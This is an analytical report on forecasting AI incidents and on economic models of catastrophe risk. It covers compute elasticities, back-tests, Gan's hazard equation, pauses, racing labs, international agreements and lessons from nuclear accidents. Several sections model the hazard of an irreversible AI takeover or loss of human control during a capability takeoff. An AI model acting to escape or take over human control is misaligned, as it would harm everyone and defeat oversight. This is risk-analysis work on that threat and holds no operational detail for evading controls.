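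Misuse can require little compute in other ways too. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates the compute needed for several campaigns of societal harm using small AI models. Each campaign needed less compute than any of the ordinary business and academic workloads the paper examined. Halting the largest training runs would leave such campaigns as feasible as before.

Another problem is that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the size of a training run as a proxy for danger today but expects that proxy to become insufficient. The paper anticipates that dangerous training runs will need less and less compute, and that much of the danger will come from training existing models further or from running them.

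Analysts can allow for this with "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. If better algorithms triple that factor every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and its elasticity is 0.443 / ln 15, or about 0.16. If physical compute stayed at its 2025 level while algorithms kept improving at that rate, the forecast for 2028 would be about 620 incidents, compared with 360 using physical compute alone. Both versions fit the past data equally well, because the efficiency factor also grows steadily with time.

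Growth in use has an even larger effect on the estimate. The usage index that Trout and colleagues built grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, almost as fast as training compute. If the model includes use as exposure, it becomes λ = kEC^η, where E is the amount of use. The elasticity of incidents per use is then

η = (0.443 − ln 4.5) / ln 5 ≈ −0.66

So the elasticity changes sign. In the same records, doubling compute is now associated with 37 percent fewer incidents per use, if the share of harms recorded stays constant. If compute had stopped growing after 2025 and use had kept growing 4.5-fold a year, this version would forecast 33,000 incidents for 2028. That forecast is not credible, but the model fits the three annual counts as well as the others do.

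Regulators thus can't use the positive elasticity to estimate how many incidents a limit on training compute would prevent. A limit could reduce incidents if it kept developers from building more harmful models, but it could also leave people increasingly using older, less reliable ones.

### Counting large models

The number of large models could predict incident rates better than the size of the leading ones, because each additional model gives users more ways to cause harm. Governments already need this number to plan their work. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

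Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models at each level of training compute from the total computing power for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that developers will spend 40 percent of this total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90 percent of the training compute. They repeat the calculation 1,000 times with different growth rates and different shares for the largest training run.

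| Models released by the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% range) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The figure for 2024 is close to the 24 models that Epoch AI found. By April 2025 there were about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶, a pace consistent with the forecast for that year. Kumar and Manning also expected two models above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, with a range of zero to five. The largest known run, Grok 4, is below that level. The known count of zero is therefore within their range, but undisclosed runs could make the true number higher. Epoch AI's separate model gives a similar median of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in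 its aggressive one. Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is only limited support for either.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the historical counts for 2020 to 2023, and their 90 percent ranges covered all of them. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so the check did not test it on unseen years.

The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has been a poor predictor of incidents so far. It rose from 4 at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later, while annual incidents rose by 56 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.25. With 45 models at the end of 2025, that elasticity gives a forecast of 273 incidents for the year, compared with the 362 recorded. Even 64 models, the top of Kumar and Manning's range, would give a forecast of only about 298.

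Fitting the elasticity to the change from 2024 to 2025 instead raises it to 0.70. For 2028, Kumar and Manning's median of 165 models then gives about 900 incidents, while the earlier elasticity gives 500. Compute continues to grow rapidly in their forecast, but both estimates are well below 1,370 because the number of models above a fixed threshold grows by a smaller factor each year. That number nearly doubles in 2025 but rises by only about 40 percent in 2028.

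Other thresholds give stranger results. No model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP before 2025, so forecasting incidents as a power of the number of models above that threshold would give zero for 2023 and 2024. Counting models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would give almost no growth in incidents, because Kumar and Manning expect a steady 14 to 16 such models each year.

These counts also miss many of the models that people misuse. Both studies use Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes models that are widely cited, expensive, popular, historically important or the best at some task. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 were on the list. The list also has a single entry for a model and its later retrained versions, even if users encounter them as separate products with different safeguards.

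### Inference compute and capability scores

Inference compute, the computing power companies use to run their models, measures exposure more closely than training compute does, but public estimates of it vary widely. Kumar and Manning assume that training released models takes 40 percent of AI compute, leaving 60 percent for inference, experiments and other uses. They note that an economic model from Epoch AI put training at 90 percent in 2024, which would leave only 10 percent for everything else.

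Spending gives a rough idea of how fast compute is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals combine training and inference, and steady growth at such rates is again hard to distinguish from a time trend. The elasticity would be 0.32 at fourfold growth and 0.40 at threefold growth.

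Training and inference compute could soon grow at different rates, which would make them easier to compare as predictors of incidents. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the share of compute used to train released models falls from 40 to 30 percent in 2027. Training compute would then grow about 3.1-fold that year, and compute for everything else about 4.8-fold. With an elasticity of 0.31 for both, incidents would grow by 42 percent if they follow training compute and 63 percent if they follow compute for other uses. The forecasts would differ by only about 15 percent after one year, so clustering could still hide the difference. Like token counts, inference compute is also an imperfect measure of use, because reasoning models need more of it per question.

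Capability growth has recently sped up, so capability can be tested against time as a predictor of incidents. The best score on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, incident growth of 56 percent a year corresponds to about 3.2 percent more incidents per point.

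If incidents depended on the index alone, they should have grown faster when the index did. Suppose the best score rose by 6 points a year until September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards. Its yearly average then rose by about 6 points from 2023 to 2024 and by 12 from 2024 to 2025. An analyst who fitted the relationship between incidents and the index to the first of these changes would have forecast about 540 incidents for 2025. The recorded number was 362, and incidents grew by about the same percentage in both years.

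This is stronger evidence against a simple ECI model than any available against a smoothed-compute model. Capability may still have an effect, since most people may not have used the new reasoning models straight away, and those models have little to do with deepfake scams. A more promising model would relate ECI only to incidents involving chatbots and agents, but the AI Incident Database has too few of these to fit the model reliably year by year.

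Forecasters can also use expert judgment, rather than a fitted curve, to estimate how risk depends on capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if capabilities progress slowly and 1 percent if they progress rapidly.

### Back-testing the forecasts

A back-test for 2025 uses only the incident counts for 2023 and 2024, which were 149 and 233. The constant-rate model averages them and forecasts 191 incidents. A power law that starts in January 2023 gives 281, a straight line 317 and the log-linear trend 364. The compute model also gives 364 if compute grows by the same factor in both years. Stanford recorded 362 incidents in 2025.

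Using each year's largest model instead of the smoothed trend would have produced a very inaccurate forecast. The largest model of 2024 was smaller than that of 2023, so the fitted elasticity is negative, about −1.6. Applying that elasticity to Grok 4's compute gives a forecast of about four incidents for 2025.

Testing a forecast for 2024 requires the incident counts that forecasters had at the time. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023, an increase of 32.3 percent, which implies 93 for 2022. Later copies of the database list 149 for 2023 and 98 for 2022.

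| Model | 2024, from counts published at the time | 2024, from revised counts | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 108 | 124 | 191 |
| Power law | 138 | 177 | 281 |
| Straight line | 153 | 200 | 317 |
| Log-linear, or compute with steady growth | 163 | 227 | 364 |
| Recorded | 233 | 233 | 362 |

The log-linear trend has the smallest error in every column. Its forecast for 2024 is 3 percent too low with the revised counts, but a forecast made in spring 2024 would have been 30 percent too low. Its average error across the real-time forecast for 2024 and the forecast for 2025 is 36 incidents, compared with 63 for the straight line, 88 for the power law and 148 for the constant rate.

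The available figures allow only a partial test for 2023. Stanford HAI reports that annual counts stayed below 100 until 2022, so a constant-rate forecast for 2023 would have been fewer than 100 incidents. There are now 149 on record for that year.

Incomplete counts can also lead people to a false explanation. The security company Surfshark downloaded the database in January 2024 for *2023 was a record year for AI incidents*. It found 87 incidents in the first half of 2023 and 36 in the second, and suggested that companies were starting to prevent incidents. Editors later added about 26 incidents for 2023. If most of these were from the second half, late recording explains much of the apparent decline.

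The very accurate forecast for 2025 also depends on which copy of the database is used, as the hackathon forecast did. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) reported 265 incidents for 2024, and using that count would have raised the log-linear forecast to 471.

Even with fixed counts, one good forecast is weak evidence. Random variation in the two earlier counts and in the 2025 count gives the log-linear forecast a standard error of about 59 incidents, so a miss of two is mostly luck. The straight line missed by 45, which is about 1.2 times its standard error of about 37. The log-linear forecast gave a count of 362 only 1.3 times the probability that the straight line did, and if clustering quadruples the variance, the straight line gave it a slightly higher probability. The same comparison favours the log-linear trend over the power law by about 11 to 1 without clustering and 1.2 to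 1 with it. Only the constant rate fails decisively both with and without clustering.

The back-test provides no evidence that compute predicts incidents better than time does, because both models make the same forecast. Both also forecast 564 incidents for 2026. Unless late records lift the count well above the estimated 355 to 430, the compute-only model could explain the shortfall only if the leading models' training compute grew less than 1.9-fold that year. Epoch AI's fivefold figure shows no such slowdown, but it covers the whole period since 2020, so one slow year would barely change it.

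## Catastrophe models that depend on capability and safety research

A model that predicts ordinary AI incidents from compute can be fitted to annual counts. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so a modeller has to build its hazard rate from assumptions about what raises and lowers the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, does this in one short equation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI without delaying development so long that a rival country catches up.

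### The hazard equation

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

Here λ is the monthly hazard rate of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and F is the capability of the most advanced model, on a scale from 0 to 1. F is 0 for an "Automated Coder", a model that fully automates software engineering, and 1 for a model that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan calls the time between these two points the takeoff period.

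The state hazard, h(F), is the danger for each month that a model of capability F is in the world. A deployed model has new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger for each unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Multiplying k(F) by the pace of progress, dF/dt, gives a monthly rate. Gan credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

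S is the stock of safety knowledge, meaning what researchers have learned about aligning, inspecting and testing models. Raising S by ln 2, or about 0.69, halves the hazard. Safety knowledge reduces state and step hazard by the same proportion, and in Gan's main version it stays fully effective as models get stronger. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's models were low-risk mainly because their capabilities were limited. In Gan's terms, that means h and k are still small, which is little evidence that S is large.

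Two more equations describe how F and S grow. A lab's compute doubles every six months, and the lab divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles its speed. Better models also help with the work, so with the same compute, capability research runs ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. Safety knowledge grows at a steady monthly rate if safety research's share of compute stays fixed. Raising that share from the usual 5 percent to 100 percent makes safety knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

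### What slowing down does to the hazard

To see the effect of speed, leave out safety knowledge for a moment. The cumulative hazard is the integral of h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt over time. Since a small step in capability, dF, takes a time of dF divided by the pace, the integral over months becomes an integral over capability levels:

H = ∫ h(F) / (dF/dt) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The first term, state hazard, depends on how long the lab spends at each level, so moving half as fast doubles it. The second term, step hazard, does not depend on the lab's pace, because the lab takes the same steps at any speed. A full pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but the lab still has to take the remaining steps later.

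Without safety research, a steady slowdown can only raise the total risk. It becomes useful if the extra months produce knowledge that protects later models. For example, we can compare takeoff periods of 10 and 20 months, assuming that h is 0.02 a month and k is 0.3 at every capability level.

| Safety knowledge gained per month | Total risk over 10 months | Total risk over 20 months |
|---|---|---|
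| None | 39% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 16% |

Slowing down raises the risk in the first two rows and lowers it in the third. Researchers would need to know how productive safety research is to tell which row applies, and nobody has measured how much it reduces the hazard rate.

### A scenario with 75 percent risk

Gan took the main numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. In its worked example, a full-speed takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group says it is highly uncertain and gives the figures "for the sake of example".

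A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386. Spread evenly over 18 months, that is 0.077 a month. In Gan's scenario, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, so the constant rate is about 16 times the scenario's hazard at the start and about one-sixteenth of it at the end.

| Month | Hazard per month in Gan's scenario | Risk so far | Risk so far at a constant 0.077 |
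|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0047 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.010 | 4% | 37% |
| 12 | 0.035 | 15% | 60% |
| 15 | 0.10 | 29% | 69% |
| 18 | 1.20 | 75% | 75% |

Most of the danger still lies ahead at month 12, though someone who trusted the constant rate would be relieved to reach that point without a catastrophe. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. If the final rate lasted a whole month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.

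The AI Futures Project supplied only the total and the duration. Gan chose the shape by assuming that progress is 28 times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start, and that each unit of capability gained at full speed is nine times as dangerous. Together these assumptions raise the hazard about 255-fold. If every unit were equally dangerous, the hazard would still climb from about 0.017 to 0.48 a month, and half of the danger would fall in the last three months. Accelerating progress is therefore enough to produce a steep rise, but the factor of 16 also depends on the assumption that units gained at full speed are more dangerous.

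The AI Futures Project's proposed risk limit also involves a constant rate. The group thinks regulation could reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent, which it translates into roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. That matches a cumulative hazard of 0.511 spread evenly over 18 months and the three companies. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the average for each company would be nearer 0.6 percent a month. The group notes that the early stages may be safer, so the monthly maximum would have to be higher than the average.

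### Where the 40 percent comes from

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Capability and compute stand still during the pause while safety research continues at its usual share, and the lab then follows the same path as before. The pause itself adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous. The knowledge gained reduces the hazard from the rest of the path by a factor of 0.356, from 1.386 to 0.493. The total hazard is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability.

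This result is an input to the model. Gan set the outcome of the pause at 40 percent and solved for the safety productivity that produces it, which is 0.086 a month, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. An assumed outcome of 60 percent would have given a reduction of about 3.6 percent a month, and an outcome of 20 percent would have given about 14.5 percent. The model is therefore not evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk.

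The AI Futures Project originally gave the 40 percent reduction for a policy under which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk, not for a pause. The group expects such a cap to push companies to choose safer designs, monitor models more closely and withdraw those caught misbehaving. Gan attributes the whole reduction to a year of extra research at the very beginning, and calls this a modelling assumption.

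Gan's answer to the regulator's question also depends on the fitted productivity of safety research. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. The scenario's ceiling for the three companies together is 0.0492 a month, about 57 times lower, so S must reach at least ln 57, or 4.05. With all compute in safety research, that takes 17.2 months. The regulator can allow 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 a rival would need to catch up. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as the fit implies, reaching that S would take more than 30 months, so no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

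The 0.57 figure is optimistic because it leaves no compute for developing the final model. A workable plan needs 0.69. In that plan, the lab spends a year only on safety research, then repeats the full-speed path with all spare compute going to safety. If half of the knowledge lost its value over the takeoff period, the plan would need 1.07, which is more than the fitted productivity.

### Lower estimates of the risk

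Gan cites estimates much lower than 75 percent. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Unlike the 75 percent estimate, these figures include the possibility that a full-speed takeoff never happens, so the probability given such a takeoff should be higher.

If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, every hazard in the scenario shrinks to about a fifth. The rate rises from about 0.001 to 0.25 a month, so a constant rate is still wrong by a factor of 16 at each end. Gan also scales the effect of the pause, so the pause now cuts the risk from 25 to 10 percent. The thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69 whether the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent.

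They stay the same because Gan tightens the ceiling in proportion to the risk, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102 when the full-speed risk is 25 percent and 0.0018 when it is 5 percent. A regulator might instead keep the original ceiling. At a full-speed risk of 5 percent, the hazard curve keeps its shape but peaks at about 0.044 a month, so full-speed development would never exceed that ceiling and no delay would be necessary.

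### When to slow down

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways to slow development. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. Another sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish. A third would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The group thinks the fourth, a cap on each company's monthly risk, would be ideal, but harder to carry out and easier for a government to abuse.

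It objects that fixed compute shares add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. It argues for slowing down late instead, when haste is most dangerous and more capable AIs could help with safety research. Gan's scenario mostly favours acting early. The table shows how many percentage points each rule cuts from a 75 percent catastrophe risk when it delays development by up to a year. A minus sign means the risk rises.

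| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of the fitted productivity | Productivity triples as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 |
| Pause, research compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 55.3 |
| Pause, all compute for customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | 65.0 |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 18.9 |

At the fitted productivity, minimum compute shares do far better than a ceiling, because safety knowledge gained early makes every later model safer. The ceiling slows the lab near the top of the capability range, where each extra month is dangerous. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, in line with the AI Futures Project's argument, the ceiling does slightly better. The disagreement about timing therefore comes largely from different views of how much stronger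 models would help safety researchers.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the ceiling because Gan assumes that a lab meets it by slowing down and moving the freed compute to safety research. The AI Futures Project instead expects companies to find other ways of lowering their assessed risk.

### Whether faster progress can lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing technology down is often the riskier choice. They point out that if dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, the danger continues for as long as society stays at that level of technology, yet many models treat a world without further progress as perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster progress both raises consumption and lowers cumulative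 risk.

They give two reasons why faster progress could lower risk. First, it shortens the time spent at each technology level, which is the state-hazard term in Gan's accounting. If existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and society stays at that level for a thousand years, the chance of catastrophe is 63 percent. Halving that time would cut it to 39 percent. Second, progress brings protective technology, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. Risk could then rise with wealth at first and later fall, a pattern Aschenbrenner had proposed in a 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. His first draft also allowed for the possibility that danger grows so strongly with the size of the economy that catastrophe may be impossible to avoid.

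Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat "transition risk", their counterpart of step hazard, separately. They argue, as quoted in the newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that running dangerous experiments earlier leaves this risk unchanged unless the hazard grows more than proportionally with speed. If it grew with the square of the speed, for example, doubling the pace would double the total step hazard. In the 2024 version of their paper, they name sufficiently extreme policy failures as another exception.

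Critics doubt that today's danger is mostly state hazard. In the forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that the hazard would fall close to zero if growth stopped, because it comes mainly from new developments. Even if so, a temporary stop would only postpone those developments, whereas a permanent one would avoid them. Another commenter argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Thorstad similarly objects that the pessimists' main risks grow with technology rather than consumption.

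Gan's model offers a way to compare the two positions, by calculating what one more month of delay is worth:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard incurred during the pause. At the start of the takeoff period, with the fitted productivity, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117, so a short pause lowers the risk. The value turns negative at month 15.9, because by then the current model is dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. From then on, finishing sooner is safer, provided that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. Gan assumes that it does, reasoning that a top-level AI still under human control could help align its successors. If dangerous models remained dangerous afterwards, a late pause would be worth more.

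The case for an early pause depends less on the fitted productivity than Gan's other results do. By the same formula, a short pause at the start lowers the risk if m is above 0.00235 / 1.386, or 0.0017 a month. The pause would therefore still lower the risk if safety research were only about a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. But a steady slowdown is harder to justify if research produces nothing, because the minimum compute shares would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

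A pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research were useless, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first argument therefore applies even to a policy meant to slow AI down. The benefit could disappear if step hazard grows more than proportionally with speed. The AI Futures Project also worries that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international agreement ends.

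The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they cover very different lengths of time. A one-year delay exposes the world to one more year of other dangers, which at 0.1 percent a year adds 0.001 to the cumulative hazard. Gan's 12-month pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.875, or by about 0.03 if the full-speed risk is only 5 percent. Permanent stagnation is much harder to defend than a short pause, because the other dangers accumulate for centuries. But the wealth argument is weak during a fast takeoff, because 18 months gives a society little time to become richer and demand more safety.

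### Racing between labs

The pace of progress also depends on choices that competing companies make. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the model to three labs that compete for commercial leadership. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all three.

A lab in this race accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

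N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent. The prize for leadership makes up a share π of the industry's value, set at one half, and κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning it. With κ at 0.075 a month, the threshold is about 0.083. A common rule for all labs needs a saving of only 0.0025. It counts the full hazard rather than each lab's third, and it ignores the prize because one of the labs will win it anyway.

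In the model, racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the labs lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow somewhat too, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

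Like the 40 percent, the speed of the race is an input. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half of their compute into research. In this model, discounting and the shared danger alone cannot explain such a fast race, so the prize has to matter a great deal. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not an observation of how real companies weigh the prize.

The model also gives reason to doubt policies that don't limit the pace of capability research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no such limit. In the model, if every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would respond by spending 75 percent of their compute on capability research, and the risk would fall only to about 54 percent. Such competition could be one of the policy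 failures that Trammell and Aschenbrenner exclude.

### Rival countries and verification

The common rule has a weakness if another country keeps developing AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a foreign rival six months behind the leading country. At the pace the common rule sets, the leader would lose its lead after about 13.6 months. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent.

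Domestic rules can raise global risk when a rival country is unrestrained. A risk ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own models from 75 to 65 percent but raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff period, which gives the rival time to catch up at a dangerous level of capability. An analyst who counts only one country's hazard can therefore miss that a rule raises the total.

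A mutual pause during which safety research continues lowers the global risk more, to 27 percent if it lasts 12 months and 7 percent if it lasts 24. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger from both countries. If the second country's development remains dangerous until it also finishes, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent. The 7 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the first country protecting the world from the second, and the model does not specify how it would do so.

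The pause also becomes harder to keep over time. Compute keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumes development needs less time to reach the other's frozen frontier the longer the pause lasts. The follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. As this warning time shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, the agreement is no longer worth its monitoring cost to the two countries after month 18.9. Halving that cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

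Gan invented the national payoffs behind those dates and set the risk from a race at 40 percent, while the rest of the scenario uses 80. At 80 percent, the leader would initially rather let a cheating rival advance than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

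## What ordinary incidents say about rare catastrophes

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so Gan had to rely on forecasters' judgment of how large the risk is. The absence of catastrophes still limits how high the hazard rate can have been, and smaller accidents might show whether it is rising.

### What quiet years can rule out

If the hazard rate is a constant h a year, the chance of T years without an event is exp(−hT). A 95 percent upper bound on h is the rate at which such a quiet record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

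exp(−hT) = 0.05, so h = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

Ten years without the event give an upper bound of about 0.30 a year on its rate, or at most a 26 percent chance of it happening next year. Lowering the bound to 1 percent a year would take 300 years without the event. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of a deadly AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent even with rapid progress, and a few more years without one could not confirm or refute that estimate.

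The bound only marks the rate above which ten quiet years become hard to explain, and is not an estimate of the true rate. A rate of 0.001 a year makes ten quiet years far more likely than a rate of 0.30 does.

It loosens if the hazard can grow, because the quiet years were then safer than the coming one. Suppose the hazard is g times as high each year as the year before, and write x for next year's hazard. Last year's hazard was x/g, the one before that x/g², and so on. The cumulative hazard over T quiet years is

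H = x × (1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/g^T) = x × (1 − g^(−T)) / (g − 1)

Setting H equal to ln 20 gives the bound on next year's hazard:

x = ln 20 × (g − 1) / (1 − g^(−T))

If ten years pass without the event while the hazard grows 50 percent a year, the sum in brackets is 1.97. The ten years are then equivalent to only about two years at next year's hazard, so the bound is 3/1.97, or about 1.52. That is five times the constant-rate bound and corresponds to a chance of up to 78 percent that the event happens next year.

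| Assumed yearly change in the hazard | What ten quiet years are worth at next year's hazard | Upper bound on next year's hazard | Chance of the event at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a third | 170 years | 0.018 | 1.7% |
| None | 10 years | 0.30 | 26% |
| Grows by 20% | 4.2 years | 0.71 | 51% |
| Grows by 50% | 2.0 years | 1.52 | 78% |
| Doubles | 1.0 year | 3.0 | 95% |

When the hazard grows quickly, a longer record without an event barely lowers the bound. At 50 percent growth a year, a century without an event would lower it only from 1.52 to 1.50, because there was almost no hazard in the early years.

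If the growth comes only from wider use, an analyst doesn't have to guess g. The bound on the risk per use is about 3 divided by the number of uses so far, and multiplying it by next year's expected number of uses gives the bound for the year. But this works only if someone has counted the uses and the risk per use is the same for old and new models. The second condition is more doubtful for AI.

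### From small accidents to large ones

Safety engineers have long tried to learn about disasters from more frequent events. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that for every major workplace injury there are about 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. People usually draw these ratios as a pyramid. If the ratios are fixed, halving the accidents at the base also halves the major injuries at the top, and a safety officer can detect the drop in accidents within months.

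Precursor analysis, which nuclear regulators use, doesn't need a fixed ratio. Analysts pick out events that went part of the way to a disaster and estimate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. The catastrophe rate is then a sum over types of precursor:

catastrophe rate = Σ (rate of precursor) × (chance that it becomes a catastrophe)

With 20 precursors a year, each with a one in a thousand chance of becoming a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate is 0.02 a year. An analyst will soon notice if the precursors double to 40, but the chance that each one becomes a catastrophe is harder to monitor. If better safeguards halve the precursors to 10 while more capable systems make each one four times as likely to end in catastrophe, the catastrophe rate doubles to 0.04 a year.

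Critics of the pyramid object that large accidents often have different causes from small ones. Non-slip floors and gloves prevent most injuries in a chemical plant but do nothing about a faulty pressure valve. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in complex systems. On that view, removing common faults one at a time may leave dangerous combinations in place.

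### The nuclear record

Nuclear power has decades of accidents and a good measure of exposure, the number of reactors in operation. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimates the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including cleanup, evacuation and $6 million for each death. Small accidents often go unreported, so the trend analysis covers only accidents that cost at least $20 million.

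They modeled the accident rate with a log-linear Poisson model, the same kind that fits the AI incident counts, but adjusted for the number of reactors. The rate fell from the 1970s, dropped markedly after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and has been roughly stable since. They recommend an estimate of 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide.

The sizes changed differently. The median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the largest losses became more extreme. Since 1980 the losses have followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.55:

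P(loss > x) = (x / $20 million)^(−0.55)

Under this formula, a loss ten times as large is only about 3.5 times as rare. One accident in 13 costs more than $2 billion, and one in 160 costs more than $200 billion. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 accidents. When the exponent is below 1, the average loss is infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum. Wheatley and colleagues estimate the expected damage to be about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if one can be ten times worse.

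A falling accident rate can coexist with such losses because small accidents make up nearly all of the count and large ones nearly all of the damage. Suppose an industry has ten $30 million accidents a year and one $10 billion accident a century. New safety rules cut the small accidents to two a year but, by making operations more complicated, raise the rate of large ones to four a century. The count falls by 80 percent, but the expected annual loss rises from $400 million to $460 million. Even at the higher rate, there is a 45 percent chance of no large accident in the next 20 years, in which case the rules will look like a complete success.

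Wheatley and colleagues suspect that something similar happened after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when the industry introduced control-room simulators and new emergency procedures. They note that better control of complex systems often suppresses small events but makes extreme ones larger. The industry probably also began to report more small accidents, which could explain part of the shift, since it would lower the median cost without making any accident cheaper. Fuller reporting can't explain Chernobyl or Fukushima, but two disasters are weak evidence for the shape of a distribution.

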